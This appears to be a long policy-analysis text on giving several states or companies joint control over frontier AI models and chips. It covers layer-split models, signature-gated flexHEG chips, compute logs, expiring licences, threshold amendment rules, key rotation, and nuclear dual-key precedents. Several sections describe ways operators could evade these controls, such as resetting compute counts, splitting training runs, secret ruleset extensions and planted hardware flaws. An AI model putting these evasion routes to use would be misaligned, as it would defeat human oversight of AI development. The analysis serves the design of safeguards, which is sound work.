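A consortium would probably face more overhead than this. Most of the systems serve a company that runs a model and a customer who wants to keep a question private, so the company can hold the weights undivided. Multiplications have more overhead when the weights are divided into shares, according to Das and colleagues. Adding parties also increases the overhead. *Federated Inference* (2026) reports that the delay on one very small neural network rose from 72 milliseconds with two parties to 158 with four, excluding network delay. Of the 62 systems, 55 assume that everyone follows the protocol, which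 rival states could not take for granted, and only four protect against participants who cheat.

Training would be harder still, because it takes billions or trillions of examples for a frontier model, and each example requires a backward pass as well as a forward one. For now, a consortium that wants to share control of a large model without relying on secure enclaves would have to split it by layers.

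### Delays, outages and stray copies

Splitting by layers sends far less data than the cryptographic methods. For the 1-billion-weight Llama model, the activations for one token are 2,048 numbers, or about 8 kilobytes at full precision. But each token has to pass through every keyholder's machines before the model can start on the next. If five keyholders are on different continents and each message takes 50 milliseconds, a token takes at least a quarter of a second. An AI agent that generates 100,000 tokens for a task would need about seven hours. Long and colleagues cite a similar speed, six tokens a second, for a 70-billion-weight model running on Petals, a 2023 system that spreads a model across many people's computers.

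The consortium could serve many users at once, so its total output might still be high. It could also put all the machines in one building and nearly eliminate the delay, but whoever controlled the building could then physically reach every part.

Every keyholder also has to stay online. If each of the five is available 99% of the time and their failures are independent, the model is down about 5% of the time, or 18 days a year. If each keyholder had a second site, equally reliable and independent of the first, downtime would fall to a few hours a year. However, each backup gives thieves another place to steal a part.

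A keyholder may not know what it is approving. Bob receives activations, which are lists of numbers, instead of the user's request, so he needs a way to see the request and check that the activations came from it. He also can't easily tell whether Alice has altered her layer since the last run. The protocol lets each party refuse to run the model, but it also lets each party change its own part without the others' consent.

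The veto works only while the parts stay separate. If the keyholders combine them once, perhaps to move the model to new machines, anyone who keeps a copy can run it alone. As with encrypted weights, a developer that trained the model before it was split may also have kept a complete copy. Alice and Bob avoid this second risk by training in separate parts from the first step. For a frontier model, that would require every partner to commit thousands of chips for weeks or months, and an outage at any of them could halt the training run.

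## AI chips that run only with several parties' signatures

Splitting a model protects only that model, because a keyholder with enough chips can leave the arrangement and train another one alone. If the chips themselves needed the keyholders' approval to run, the control would cover any model trained or run on them. In *Part II* of the series on chips with guarantee processors, Petrie and Aarne (2025) explain how engineers could build such a system, which they call flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG.

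### The processor, the enclosure and the interlock

To check the AI chip's work against a ruleset, the guarantee processor needs a reliable clock, protected storage and enough computing power to repeat a sample of the chip's calculations. Petrie and Aarne suggest about 1/192 of the computing power of Nvidia's Blackwell chip, enough to match one of that chip's 192 main computing blocks. If a repeated calculation gives a different answer, the chip is not doing what its owner declared.

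A secure enclosure surrounds both processors. The simpler kind is tamper-evident, so opening it leaves signs an inspector can find. That may deter a state that wants to cheat in secret, but not one that breaks the agreement openly. To stop open violations, the enclosure has to disable the AI chip before anyone can reach the guarantee processor. Sensors could monitor a fine conductive mesh in the walls, and a break in the mesh could release a surge of electricity that burns out the chip. A battery would keep the sensors working when the power is off.

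Heat and repairs make such an enclosure hard to build. An AI chip gives off up to 1,200 watts, so the walls have to let coolant through without letting tools in. Chips also fail often. Meta's training run for its Llama 3 model, on 16,000 chips, was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. If nobody may open a sealed enclosure, the operator has to install spare chips inside or discard the whole unit when something breaks.

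The third part, the interlock, sits on the only path by which data and instructions enter the chip. An attacker might feed false readings to a processor that monitors the chip from outside that path, but the interlock handles the data itself. It can also encrypt data leaving the chip.

An interlock closer to the AI chip has to handle more data. Nvidia's H100 chip exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its memory, 900 with neighbouring chips and 128 with the wider network. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting this traffic would take computing equal to about 11%, 3% and 0.5% of the chip's capacity, respectively. They therefore favour putting the interlock in the network card, which can also be replaced with one from another manufacturer. But in Nvidia's large racks, 72 chips communicate over links that bypass the network card. The card would have to read the chips' memory to follow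 what happened inside the rack, and a sophisticated attacker might be able to falsify those readings.

### Counting the signatures

Consumer devices typically accept new firmware, the low-level code that runs the hardware, only if the manufacturer has signed it. A flexHEG device would require signatures from several parties before it accepted a new ruleset. The guarantee processor would check them as follows:

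1. It computes a digital fingerprint of the update.
2. It looks up each signer in a stored list, and skips anyone who is not on it.
3. It skips any signer it has already counted.
4. It checks the signature against the fingerprint, using the signer's public key, and counts the signer if the signature is valid.
5. It accepts the update as soon as the count reaches the threshold. If the signatures run out first, it rejects the update.

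Suppose an update needs signatures from three of five states. It arrives with two valid signatures from France, one from Japan, one that Brazil gave to an earlier draft, and one from a chip company that is not an authorized signer. Only France and Japan count, so the device rejects the update. If Brazil signs the final version, the device accepts it.

The device checks each signature separately instead of checking one combined threshold signature. This takes slightly more work, but it leaves proof of which states approved the rule. Petrie and Aarne suggest varying the threshold, with a supermajority required to replace the whole system and fewer signatures to change a number within an agreed range. An update could also change the list of signers, so the keyholders need rules for changing it.

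Besides counting signatures, the device must refuse any update older than its current version, because an old update's signatures are still valid. The circuit that checks them also needs physical protection. Attackers have made some devices accept unsigned firmware by interfering with the hardware during the check, and requiring more signatures would not prevent this.

### A compute limit that needs approval

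Suppose the five states agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations unless three of them approve the run. To enforce this, the guarantee processors need a reliable total of the operations in a training run that may use many thousands of chips.

In Petrie and Aarne's method, each interlock keeps a log and counts the operations its own chip performs. Before the chip sends data to another chip, its interlock sends its whole log. The receiving interlock adds any chips missing from its own log and keeps the higher count for those already listed.

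Separate entries for each chip prevent double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If the chips kept only a single total, B would report 3,000, and A would add that to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries, the log shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, for a correct total of 3,000. A log covering a million chips would take only about 30 megabytes.

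The guarantee processor then blocks any step that would take the total above 10²⁶, unless it has received a permit for that run with three valid signatures.

A developer might try to reset the count by saving a partly trained model and loading it again as if it were ordinary data. To prevent this, the interlock records a fingerprint of data from outside. The data is acceptable if an auditor has inspected it, or after a long enough wait. With a three-month wait, a developer would need ten successive runs and more than two years of waiting to reach 10²⁷ operations without approval.

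Some computation would still escape the count. If chips generate many practice answers and pass on only the best, the log may omit the work that went into the rest. A developer could also train several models separately, each below the limit, and combine them into a system that sends each question to the most suitable one. Petrie and colleagues expect this to work less well than one large model, and think limits could account for it. They also concede that a chip cannot detect intent. A model that searches software for weaknesses does the same calculations whether its user wants to repair or exploit them.

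### Expiring licences as an off-switch

A signed update has no effect if the chip's owner never installs it. The keyholders could send a stop signal, but the owner controls what reaches the chip and could block it. Petrie and colleagues conclude that the only reliable remote off-switch is a licence that expires. The chip needs a new licence at regular intervals and stops if the keyholders don't issue one. Each licence can also specify the oldest ruleset it will accept. Licences can arrive by any route, including on a storage device carried into an isolated building.

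A shorter licence makes a new rule take effect sooner but gives operators more work. With a three-month licence, an owner could ignore an update for up to three months. That delay might be acceptable for a change to the compute limit but is much too long for stopping a dangerous run that is under way.

A high threshold protects chip owners when signatures are needed to impose a new rule, because few restrictions will win enough support, but it puts owners at risk when chips need a signed licence to keep running. If four of five states must sign the licence, any two can shut down every chip by refusing, whereas all five would have to refuse if one signature were enough. Petrie and colleagues mention both arrangements without choosing between them. It would make sense to require only one signature for ordinary use and several for the largest training runs.

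Petrie and Aarne warn that a state could attack a chip's off-switch by stealing the keys that authorise devices, or by planting a hidden flaw that disables a rival's chips on a signal or makes them produce subtle errors. Requiring several signatures makes stolen keys less useful but does not protect against a hidden flaw. Letting unlicensed chips keep doing small or pre-approved jobs could limit the damage from refused licences. However, the keyholders could not force owners to install repairs to this fallback mode, so any loophole in it might be permanent.

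### Four ways to add it to a chip

Petrie and Aarne compare four versions, which differ in security and in how soon they could be ready:

| Version | What changes | Can it block a job? | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated | The manufacturer builds the guarantee processor into the AI chip or its circuit board. | Yes | It takes years and needs the manufacturer's help. |
| Retrofitted | Engineers add a component, such as a new network card, to an existing machine. | Yes, if the component controls the data path | An attacker can disconnect it more easily, so it needs a strong enclosure. |
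| Firmware | The manufacturer reprograms processors that the chip already has. | Yes | It depends on the security already in the chip, and outsiders find proprietary designs hard to check. |
| Software | A program in a secure enclave on the host computer records the work. | No | The owner can simply run other software. |

The software version can still show what a developer did, which may be enough for a company that faces domestic inspections, but it cannot force anyone to seek approval. Firmware is the quickest version that could require approval, but changing it normally requires the manufacturer's signature. The manufacturer is therefore in effect the only keyholder at present, and would have to agree to share that power.

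Integrated hardware offers the best security but would take the longest to deploy. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to change all leading designs. Based on the research institute Epoch AI's analysis of Nvidia's sales, older chips would then remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The full change would therefore take 3.7 to 7.9 years after manufacturers start serious work. If they had started in December 2026, it would be complete between mid-2030 and late 2034. It would take longer if growth in computing power slowed, because companies would keep using older chips for frontier development. Even after the change, older chips could run or fine-tune smaller models.

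Petrie and Aarne wanted deployment by 2027, in time for the large data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. Integrated hardware cannot meet that date. They proposed a $10 million to $100 million outside research programme to develop a network-card version with a tamper-evident enclosure. If this version proved easy to fit to existing machines, they thought it could be in use within two to four years.

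They also guess that developers would typically tolerate a 1–2% increase in cost, or $100–200 million on a $10 billion data centre. They put the figure at 5% if regulation required the system, and 20% if there were high-level support. These figures describe what buyers might accept, not what the hardware would cost.

### Chips that rival blocs could trust

States would have to trust a device that could stop their own chips. Each state's experts could study an open design, but they might still miss a subtle weakness. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the NSA deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They recommend that rival states design the most sensitive parts together and justify every choice, which would make a planted flaw harder to explain away. Joint design matters most for the enclosure, because engineers can prove more about a program or a circuit than about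 a physical barrier.

States that cannot work together could duplicate parts. They could require agreement between two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and put one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. Petrie and Aarne also describe a version in which a majority of three processors decides, so one faulty or rigged processor could not stop the chip. Duplication might raise the extra cost from 5% to 10%, but Petrie and Aarne think the proposal could still be viable at 10%.

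The factory also needs checking, because someone could alter the chips during production even if the design is sound. Aarne and Petrie suggest on-site observers from each bloc, random assignment of chips to testing centres, and a random mix of devices for each customer. Inspectors would also thoroughly test perhaps one in every 1,000 finished devices and take detailed images of some of their chips.

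If inspectors test a share p of all devices, the chance that they pick at least one of n compromised devices is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With one device in 1,000 and a batch of 1,000 compromised devices, this is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. The result depends heavily on the size of the batch:

| Compromised devices | Chance of picking at least one |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

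Inspectors would need to test about three devices in 1,000 to have a 95% chance of picking at least one from the batch of 1,000. They would also have to recognise the flaw, and if the tests reveal only half of all flaws, the 63% chance falls to 39%.

Devices could also be altered after delivery, so Aarne and Petrie want a register of chips, random visits to data centres and logs of when each device was switched off. They expect intelligence agencies to look for cheating as well. The hardware would reduce but not eliminate the need for inspectors, at least in early versions.

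### One compromised device and the chips outside the system

Training a frontier model in secret would require compromising many chips. Running or fine-tuning a model against the rules might take only a few, and Aarne and Petrie concede that extracting a powerful model might take just one. Random sampling would almost certainly miss a single compromised chip.

Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but cannot say what it would cost per device. They know of no public attack on the four security devices with the highest American certification for physical protection, although researchers broke an older model from one of the makers. If opening a chip cost $20,000, a government could easily afford to open one to copy a model, but opening 100,000 to train a new one would cost $2 billion and be hard to hide. FlexHEG therefore looks much more promising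 for sharing control over large training runs than for keeping existing weights under joint control.

The system also cannot control AI chips without guarantee processors, which manufacturers have already sold in large numbers. Aarne and Petrie propose a census to find these chips and a recall to refit some of them. They expect good coverage because a few companies own most of the chips, but they accept that nobody could rule out a secret government data centre. They would probably exempt the graphics chips in home computers, which are too scattered to recall. The existing devices also could not stop a country with its own chip factories from making unrestricted chips again, though its partners could punish it.

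### Chip-tracking laws and Nvidia's response

Published prototypes cover only parts of this design. Petrie and Aarne mention one that monitors a chip's power use. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have also demonstrated a way to check the location of Nvidia's H100 chips. The method times a chip's reply to a message from a trusted computer. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. A chip can delay its answer to seem farther away, but it cannot seem closer unless someone has stolen the key that proves its identity.

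American lawmakers want location checks because smugglers have sent restricted chips to China. The Chip Security Act, introduced in both houses of Congress in May 2025, would require them for advanced export-controlled chips. MeriTalk's *Sen. Cotton Introduces Bill to Safeguard Advanced AI Chips* reports that the original Senate bill gave companies six months to comply. Exporters would also have to report chips that had been diverted or tampered with. The bill ordered a study of other security mechanisms, which the government could later require. That clause might eventually lead to hardware like flexHEG, but none of the reported provisions requires an off-switch or gives a second country a say.

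The bill has had strong support but has moved slowly. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version in March 2026 by 42 votes to none, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) reported a plan to add it to the Senate's annual defence bill. Lawmakers were still trying to attach it in early December, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

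Nvidia long resisted tighter export controls. The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track* recounts that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence" of anyone smuggling the company's AI chips to China. Tracking adds costs for manufacturers, and an off-switch would probably worry foreign customers more than tracking would, since another government might use it against them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, argues that location checks would help sales, because officials could approve more exports if they could detect diversion.

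By late 2026 Nvidia had moved towards tracking its chips with Fleet Intelligence, a program that customers install themselves and that uses network delays and operating data to estimate where chips are. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that the program was voluntary at first, and that Nvidia then required it for Southeast Asian cloud companies that wanted official partner status. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require the program at certain cloud companies outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that the program already covered more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia planned physical inspections but had not disclosed any penalties.

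Fleet Intelligence resembles the software version of flexHEG: it can reveal that a chip is missing but cannot stop a chip from running. It also gives information to Nvidia and American officials, not to a group of keyholders. Petrie and colleagues nevertheless hoped that export controls would create a market for secure hardware that states could later adapt for joint use. They pointed to the AI diffusion rule of January 2025, which required strong protection for some models in foreign data centres. The Trump administration confirmed in May 2025 that it would rescind that rule, which removed one expected source of demand for the hardware.

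## Changing the keyholders and the rules

A system of joint control that lasts for years will need new keyholders when old ones resign, lose their keys or go out of business. It will also need new rules as the technology changes. In Petrie and Aarne's chip design, a signed update can change who approves later updates and how many signatures those updates need, so anyone who can pass such an update can undo every other protection.

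Suppose companies A, B and C control a model under a two-of-three threshold, which also applies to amendments. A and B vote to replace C with a firm that A owns. A now controls two of the three keys and can act without B, which may not have foreseen this when it voted.

A high threshold for dangerous acts is of little use if fewer keyholders can amend the rules. If releasing a model's weights takes all five keyholders but an amendment takes three, three of them can lower the release threshold to three and release the weights. The real threshold for any act is the smaller of its own threshold and the amendment threshold. Changing the amendment threshold must also take at least that many keyholders, or a smaller group could lower it first and then amend the other rules.

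If amendments require all five keyholders to agree, the other four can never replace one that dies or loses its key, and a keyholder that turns hostile can veto its own removal. A four-of-five rule solves both problems but lets any four expel the fifth. A waiting period would at least give the fifth time to object publicly, or to stop hosting the model.

### Voting rules that a group would keep

In *Choosing How to Choose* (2004), the economists Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson asked which voting rules a group would keep if it used those rules to vote on replacing them. In their model, members don't know which proposals will come up, but each knows their own likelihood of favouring change. Those who seldom want change tend to prefer a high threshold. A t-of-n rule is self-stable if no other threshold can get the t votes needed to replace it.

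Suppose five keyholders approve model releases under a three-of-five rule. Two are happy with it, but the other three prefer four-of-five and propose an amendment. It passes with their three votes, so the old rule was not self-stable. The new rule is self-stable, because returning to three-of-five would take four votes and only two keyholders want to.

Some groups have no self-stable rule. For example, three of five keyholders might want a threshold of two, while the other two want a threshold of three. If the threshold is three, the first three have enough votes to lower it to two. The other two then have enough votes to raise it again. Every other threshold is unstable too, assuming that each keyholder prefers thresholds closer to their favourite.

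Barberà and Jackson also studied constitutions with one threshold for ordinary decisions and another for amendments. If amendments required four votes, neither side in the last example could change the rule. But this protects whatever threshold the group started with. In the first example, it would keep three-of-five even though most keyholders want more caution. Preferences may also change after the group is founded. A company about to finish a powerful model will probably want easier approvals than it did when a rival was ahead.

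### Rulesets that expire

Aarne and Petrie consider how several states could update the rules on AI chips. In their basic version, a small group of major states or blocs must all sign each new ruleset. A ruleset expires after about three months, but a majority can extend it if the group cannot agree on a new one. They also discuss several alternatives, and every option that prevents one abuse leaves room for another:

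| Rule | What it prevents | What it allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every keyholder must sign a new ruleset. | A majority writes rules to suit its own politics. | The keyholder most willing to take risks blocks every safety rule. |
| A ruleset passes with k of n votes. | One state blocks a rule that nearly all the others want. | A coalition slows down the chips or models that one state relies on. |
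| Rulesets expire. | A chip owner avoids new rules by never installing them. | A keyholder refuses to sign anything until the others give in to its demands. |
| Some of the keyholders can extend the current ruleset. | A single holdout shuts down everyone's chips. | Keyholders agree to stricter rules, then secretly extend the old ones for themselves. |
| Expired chips fall back on a restrictive ruleset that nobody can revoke. | A dispute stops all computing. | Owners exploit a flaw in the fallback that nobody can force them to repair. |
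| The first ruleset limits what later ones may contain. | A later majority turns the rules against one state. | Keyholders exploit a loosely worded limit, or a strict one blocks a rule that everyone needs. |
| Under a ratchet, rules can only become more permissive. | Keyholders add abusive restrictions later. | Developers exploit a new danger that the rules can no longer cover. |

Under k-of-n voting, Aarne and Petrie expect each major state to demand enough votes to block a ruleset alone. They put that number at n − k, but it should be n − k + 1. If a ruleset needs 67 of 100 votes, a state needs 34 to block it, because a state with 33 can be outvoted by the other 67. Only two states can hold 34 votes each, so a third great power that wanted a veto would have to negotiate a higher threshold. States might accept the risk of being outvoted if none could predict which of them would lose. Some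 might welcome it as a check on a state that was becoming too powerful.

Expiry is most dangerous when one keyholder has secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips. That keyholder could refuse to sign any new ruleset, and when the current one expired, everyone else's chips would shut down while its own kept running. Letting the other keyholders extend the current ruleset prevents this, but makes it easier to cheat. For example, all five keyholders could sign a stricter ruleset, while a few of them also sign an extension of the old one for use in their own data centres. The chips there would keep running under the old rules because they can't detect that a newer ruleset exists.

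With five keyholders, the number of signatures that an extension requires has these effects:

| Signatures needed to extend | Keyholders needed to extend in secret | Keyholders needed to hold the system hostage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

Making one abuse harder therefore makes the other easier. With only three blocs and majority extension, any two could do either to the third.

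Other safeguards could make secret extensions harder. Chips could report which ruleset they are running, but a state could claim that some chips were lost in transit and install them in a hidden data centre. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers its signatures and will not sign conflicting rulesets, but they leave the details to further research. A keyholder with a second copy of its key could get around this. Petrie and Aarne note that proving a keyholder has not signed something would probably require evidence from every device containing its key.

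A fallback ruleset could let companies keep running existing models while stopping research on new ones. Aarne and Petrie think some people might then welcome the veto, because frontier AI development could continue only while every major power consented. But they doubt a major state would accept being shut out of that research indefinitely. They also expect a fallback to be very hard to build into early versions, because one that allows too much weakens every later rule and one that allows too little hardly protects anyone.

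Limits on future rules are hard to write in a form that a chip can check. For example, it is unclear whether "no ruleset may disadvantage a particular state" would forbid a uniform cap on computing, which would mostly affect the state with the largest data centres.

The simplest way to ensure that rules can only be loosened is to make updates voluntary, since chip owners will install only those that benefit them. The first ruleset would then have to be very strict. Aarne and Petrie imagine states agreeing after a major AI incident to ban all large computing jobs, then adding exceptions for particular kinds. However, better algorithms could eventually make smaller jobs dangerous, and states would be unable to lower the limit. Chips with newer rules could still block transfers of advanced models to chips with older ones, which would restore some control.

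An advantage of the basic version over several of these alternatives is that the current rules stay in force if the keyholders disagree but a majority wants to carry on.

### Passing a key to new keyholders

Encrypted weights need a different method, because a divided decryption key has no ruleset to update. The usual method is proactive secret sharing, which Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues designed for secrets that must last for years (*Proactive secret sharing*, 1995). Keyholders regularly replace their shares without changing the secret, so a thief cannot collect the shares one at a time.

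The earlier example divided the secret 11 into shares of 16, 4 and 9, any two of which recover it. To refresh them, each keyholder secretly picks a line that equals zero at x = 0. Suppose they pick 3x, 6x and x. Each sends the others the values at their points, and everyone adds the results to their old share, again modulo 17:

- Keyholder 1: 16 + 3 + 6 + 1 = 26, which leaves 9
- Keyholder 2: 4 + 6 + 12 + 2 = 24, which leaves 7
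- Keyholder 3: 9 + 9 + 18 + 3 = 39, which leaves 5

Any two of the new shares still give 11. But a thief who stole keyholder 1's share before the refresh and keyholder 2's afterwards would have 16 and 7, which give 8.

Herzberg and colleagues give the example of a secret that lasts five years. If the keyholders refresh their shares every week, a thief has one week, rather than five years, to steal enough of them. The method works if the attacker compromises fewer than half of the keyholders in each period and everyone erases their old shares.

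It also lets the other keyholders restore a lost share without seeing it. Moti Yung, one of the paper's four authors, lost his part of the key to the cryptographers' association's 2025 election, which forced the association to annul the result. The method could not have saved that election, because all three parts of the key were required and the other two trustees didn't have enough information to restore his.

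Replacing keyholders takes more care, because simply handing over their shares can expose the key. Hacking Distributed's *Decentralize Your Secrets with CHURP* (2019) gives an example with five keyholders, any three of whom can recover the key, and an attacker who can control two at a time. The attacker takes the first two keyholders' shares. The second and third keyholders then pass their shares to their replacements. The attacker now controls both replacements, so it gets the third share and can recover the key.

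In a safer method, enough of the old keyholders split their shares among the new ones, who combine the pieces into new shares. *Pivot* (2026) describes a version in which the group can also change its size and threshold. Checks stop an old keyholder from sending pieces that would change the private key, which nobody rebuilds at any point. The public key stays the same, so the group does not have to encrypt its files again.

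*CHURP* (Maram, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) presents a protocol that lets a group hand over a key to a new group even if none of the old members stay. The protocol is secure as long as an attacker controls fewer than half of the old group and fewer than half of the new one. Its developers describe their code as a research prototype that is not meant for deployment. *Communication-Efficient Proactive Secret Sharing for Dynamic Groups with Dishonest Majorities* (Eldefrawy, Lepoint and Leroux, 2019) presents a method for groups whose membership changes and in which most members may be dishonest.

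Secret-sharing protocols do not determine who should hold a share. In CHURP, keyholders agree on a new threshold outside the protocol. Under a three-of-five threshold, any three keyholders can pass the key to whomever they like, or rebuild it themselves, even if the group's constitution requires four votes to admit a new member. A chip that counts signatures can enforce a higher threshold for amendments. To do the same with secret sharing, the consortium would have to keep the shares in hardware that releases or transfers them only after enough approvals.

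### Old shares of an unchanged key

Refreshing shares does not disable the old ones. In the example, the secret is still 11, so the original shares of 16 and 4 can recover it. If keyholders 1 and 2 left the consortium with copies of those shares, they could decrypt anything protected by that key, including models encrypted after they left.

Departing keyholders cannot prove that they have deleted every copy of their key shares. Suppose all five original keyholders in a three-of-five scheme eventually leave, and each has an independent 30% chance of having kept their share. There is then a 16% chance that at least three shares survive, which is enough to recover the key. The former keyholders' salaries and reputations may no longer depend on the consortium.

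The consortium could create a new key whenever a member leaves, which would protect models encrypted afterwards. To protect older models, it would have to re-encrypt them with new data keys and destroy every old encrypted copy. A former member who had kept an old file and a share of the old key would still need some former colleagues to decrypt the file, but no current keyholder could stop them.

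Retiring a signing key is easier because the machines that check signatures can stop accepting it. Copies of the key are then useless on every machine that has made the change. Internet operators have recently done this on a very large scale.

### How the internet changes its root key

The Domain Name System translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. Digital signatures let computers check that nobody has altered the answers, and each level of the system authenticates the one below. Wijayatunga (2026) explains in *Root Zone KSK Rollover* that the top level has no level above to authenticate it. Resolvers, the computers that look up addresses for users, must therefore already have its public key. ICANN, a non-profit corporation, manages this root key and uses it at signing ceremonies. In 2018, seven keyholders shared a backup of the private key, according to PortSwigger's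 *Important insights gleaned from first-ever root key roll, says ICANN*.

The latest change of key has four steps:

1. In 2024 ICANN generated the new key.
2. On 11 January 2025 it published the new key, with a signature from the old one. Resolvers that update automatically had to see it for 30 days before they trusted it.
3. On 11 October 2026 ICANN began signing with the new key.
4. On 11 January 2027 it plans to revoke the old key.

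When ICANN (2026) announced the switch, it explained that both keys stay valid during the changeover, which gives operators time to find and fix outdated settings. In July 2026 ICANN reported that more than 95% of the resolvers supplying data had accepted the new key. The switch went ahead as planned, according to a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS (*ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表*, 2026), although ICANN was still assessing reports of problems on some systems.

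Resolvers accept the new key because the old one signed it, so whoever controls the current key can choose its successor. The 30-day wait gives operators time to notice a key that ICANN never announced, and they can reject a successor by manually choosing which key to trust. The owner of a chip with a guarantee processor would not have that choice, so a similar delay would be even more valuable for chips. A chip could display a proposed keyholder's name for 30 days before counting that keyholder's signatures.

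ICANN's experience also shows that regular key changes can slip by years. It intended to replace the root key every three years, but the first replacement came in October 2018, a year late, and the second took another eight years. Verisign, which operates part of the internet's naming system, says the pandemic forced ICANN to hold its ceremonies with remote attendance in 2021. ICANN then generated a key in 2023 but abandoned it because the hardware holding it was nearing the end of its life, according to slides published by NOG.FI, a network operators' group. The old root key kept working throughout these delays. AI chips whose rulesets expire after three months would have shut down, so their keyholders would need a tested way to sign remotely.

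### Emergencies, successors and court orders

An emergency power can become a way around the threshold. If two of five keyholders can approve an urgent change that normally needs four, they can approve any change that they describe as urgent. A safer rule would let a small group pause a model briefly but make no other changes. For example, two keyholders could suspend it for 72 hours, after which it would restart unless four voted to keep it off. The rule should also limit repeated suspensions, or the same two could suspend it again every three days.

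A pause can still do harm, for example if a state uses it to disable a rival's systems during a crisis. For urgent repairs, the keyholders could agree in advance on a narrow range of settings that a smaller group may adjust, as Petrie and Aarne suggest for routine changes.

The threshold should not fall automatically when keyholders become unreachable. If a three-of-five scheme drops two unreachable members and continues as two-of-three, an attacker who can cut off two keyholders needs two approvals instead of three. Keeping the threshold at three is harder on the remaining members, because all three must approve, but it removes this incentive to cut keyholders off.

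A keyholder can also become a different entity. When the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, Russia took over its permanent seat on the United Nations Security Council, including the veto. To avoid settling such questions during a crisis, a consortium should decide beforehand what happens to a state's key if the state splits, merges or loses its government in a coup. Companies raise the same problem more often. If one keyholder buys another, it gets a second key, and if a keyholder goes bankrupt, its creditors might try to sell the key to the highest bidder. A sensible rule would suspend a company's key whenever its ownership changes, until the other keyholders approve the new owner. This rule works only if the suspended company cannot veto the decision, so it conflicts with a requirement that every keyholder approve every amendment.

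A keyholder may also face a court order to sign, to refuse or to surrender its share. No government should have more than t − 1 keyholders within its reach, or it could approve an act alone, and no more than n − t, or it could block one alone. A three-of-five scheme can have up to two keyholders in each country, but a four-of-five scheme can have only one, so it needs five countries. Nationality is an imperfect guide to a government's reach, because a government may also have power over a foreign company's local staff or bank accounts.

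If the order is secret, the other keyholders may not know to respond. If officials take a single copy of a share, the next regular refresh makes that copy useless for attacking the current set. Refreshes do not help if the officials can also demand each new share.

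## Dual-key control of nuclear weapons

The closest precedent for states sharing control of a dangerous technology comes from the Cold War, when the United States placed nuclear weapons with its NATO allies. American law barred the government from handing over the warheads in peacetime, but allied crews operated many of the missiles and aircraft that would carry them. Using a weapon was supposed to require the consent of both countries, though in practice much depended on who controlled the base.

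### Thor missiles in Britain

In February 1958 the United States agreed to supply Britain with Thor missiles. *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) describes how the two countries controlled the 60 missiles. Royal Air Force crews operated the missiles, and American officers had custody of the nuclear warheads. Orders reached each squadron through two separate chains of command. A British officer then turned one key to start the launch sequence, and an American officer turned another to arm the warhead.

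The original plan would have given the Americans stronger control, because the warheads would have stayed in storage until a crisis. But fitting them would have taken 24 to 57 hours, depending on where they were stored, and British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack. A Thor with its warhead already fitted could be ready in 15 minutes, and from May 1960 the warheads stayed on the missiles. A letter to the US Secretary of State that month pointed out that America's only real control was now one of the two firing keys, so Britain could claim "exclusive custody" as plausibly as America could.

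The key system also had faults. In 1960 a British officer accidentally armed a Thor by leaning on the American keyway, and engineers had to correct the problem in all the missiles. Another officer recalled that looking for ways around the two keys was "a game we all played", apparently to find weaknesses. Twigge and Scott think British crews might have been able to arm the missiles without American consent. They consider the reverse almost inconceivable because only one American took part in each launch, so Britain, which supplied the crews, had the stronger veto.

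The keys also controlled only the launch, not the preparations for it. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the head of Britain's Bomber Command, Air Marshal Sir Kenneth Cross, had 59 of the 60 Thors brought to 15 minutes' readiness, apparently without consulting the Americans. American officers in Britain would have noticed, but historians have found no sign that senior officials in Washington knew. Either government could have stopped a launch, but one commander could raise the missiles' readiness, which might have alarmed the Soviet Union.

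### Jupiter missiles and aircraft on alert

The United States also placed 30 Jupiter missiles in Italy and 15 in Turkey. Under its agreement with the United States, Turkey owned the missiles but not the warheads, according to Bernstein's *Cuban Missile Crisis*. *Operation of NATO Stockpile Program* (1962) describes what a State Department observer saw when he joined an inspection of allied nuclear bases in April 1962.

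Each Jupiter site had three missiles standing upright with their warheads attached. An American officer in the launch van wore the keys needed to fuel and prepare them. A second officer, apparently from the host country, kept the firing key in a safe and could remove it only after receiving an authenticated order from NATO headquarters. Host-country soldiers controlled the gate and guarded the missiles. Usually one American air policeman patrolled inside the fence, and he could use his pistol only in self-defense.

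The observer called American custody of the Jupiter warheads "essentially symbolic". The Americans could not lower a missile to remove its warhead without the host's crew. He thought allied forces could easily take the weapons at these bases whenever they felt they needed them. Only American specialists at NATO headquarters calculated the Jupiters' targets, a safeguard the other weapons lacked, so rebels who seized a missile probably could not have aimed it at anything nearby.

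At a West German air base, two fighter-bombers stood ready to take off with American nuclear bombs. A German guard with a machine pistol and one American custodian stood beside each plane. The American could use his pistol only to defend himself or if the Germans asked him to. Nobody was supposed to go near the bombs alone, and the original plan was for two Americans to watch each other. By 1962 the second person was often an ally, so the country the rule was meant to restrain supplied one of the two people enforcing it.

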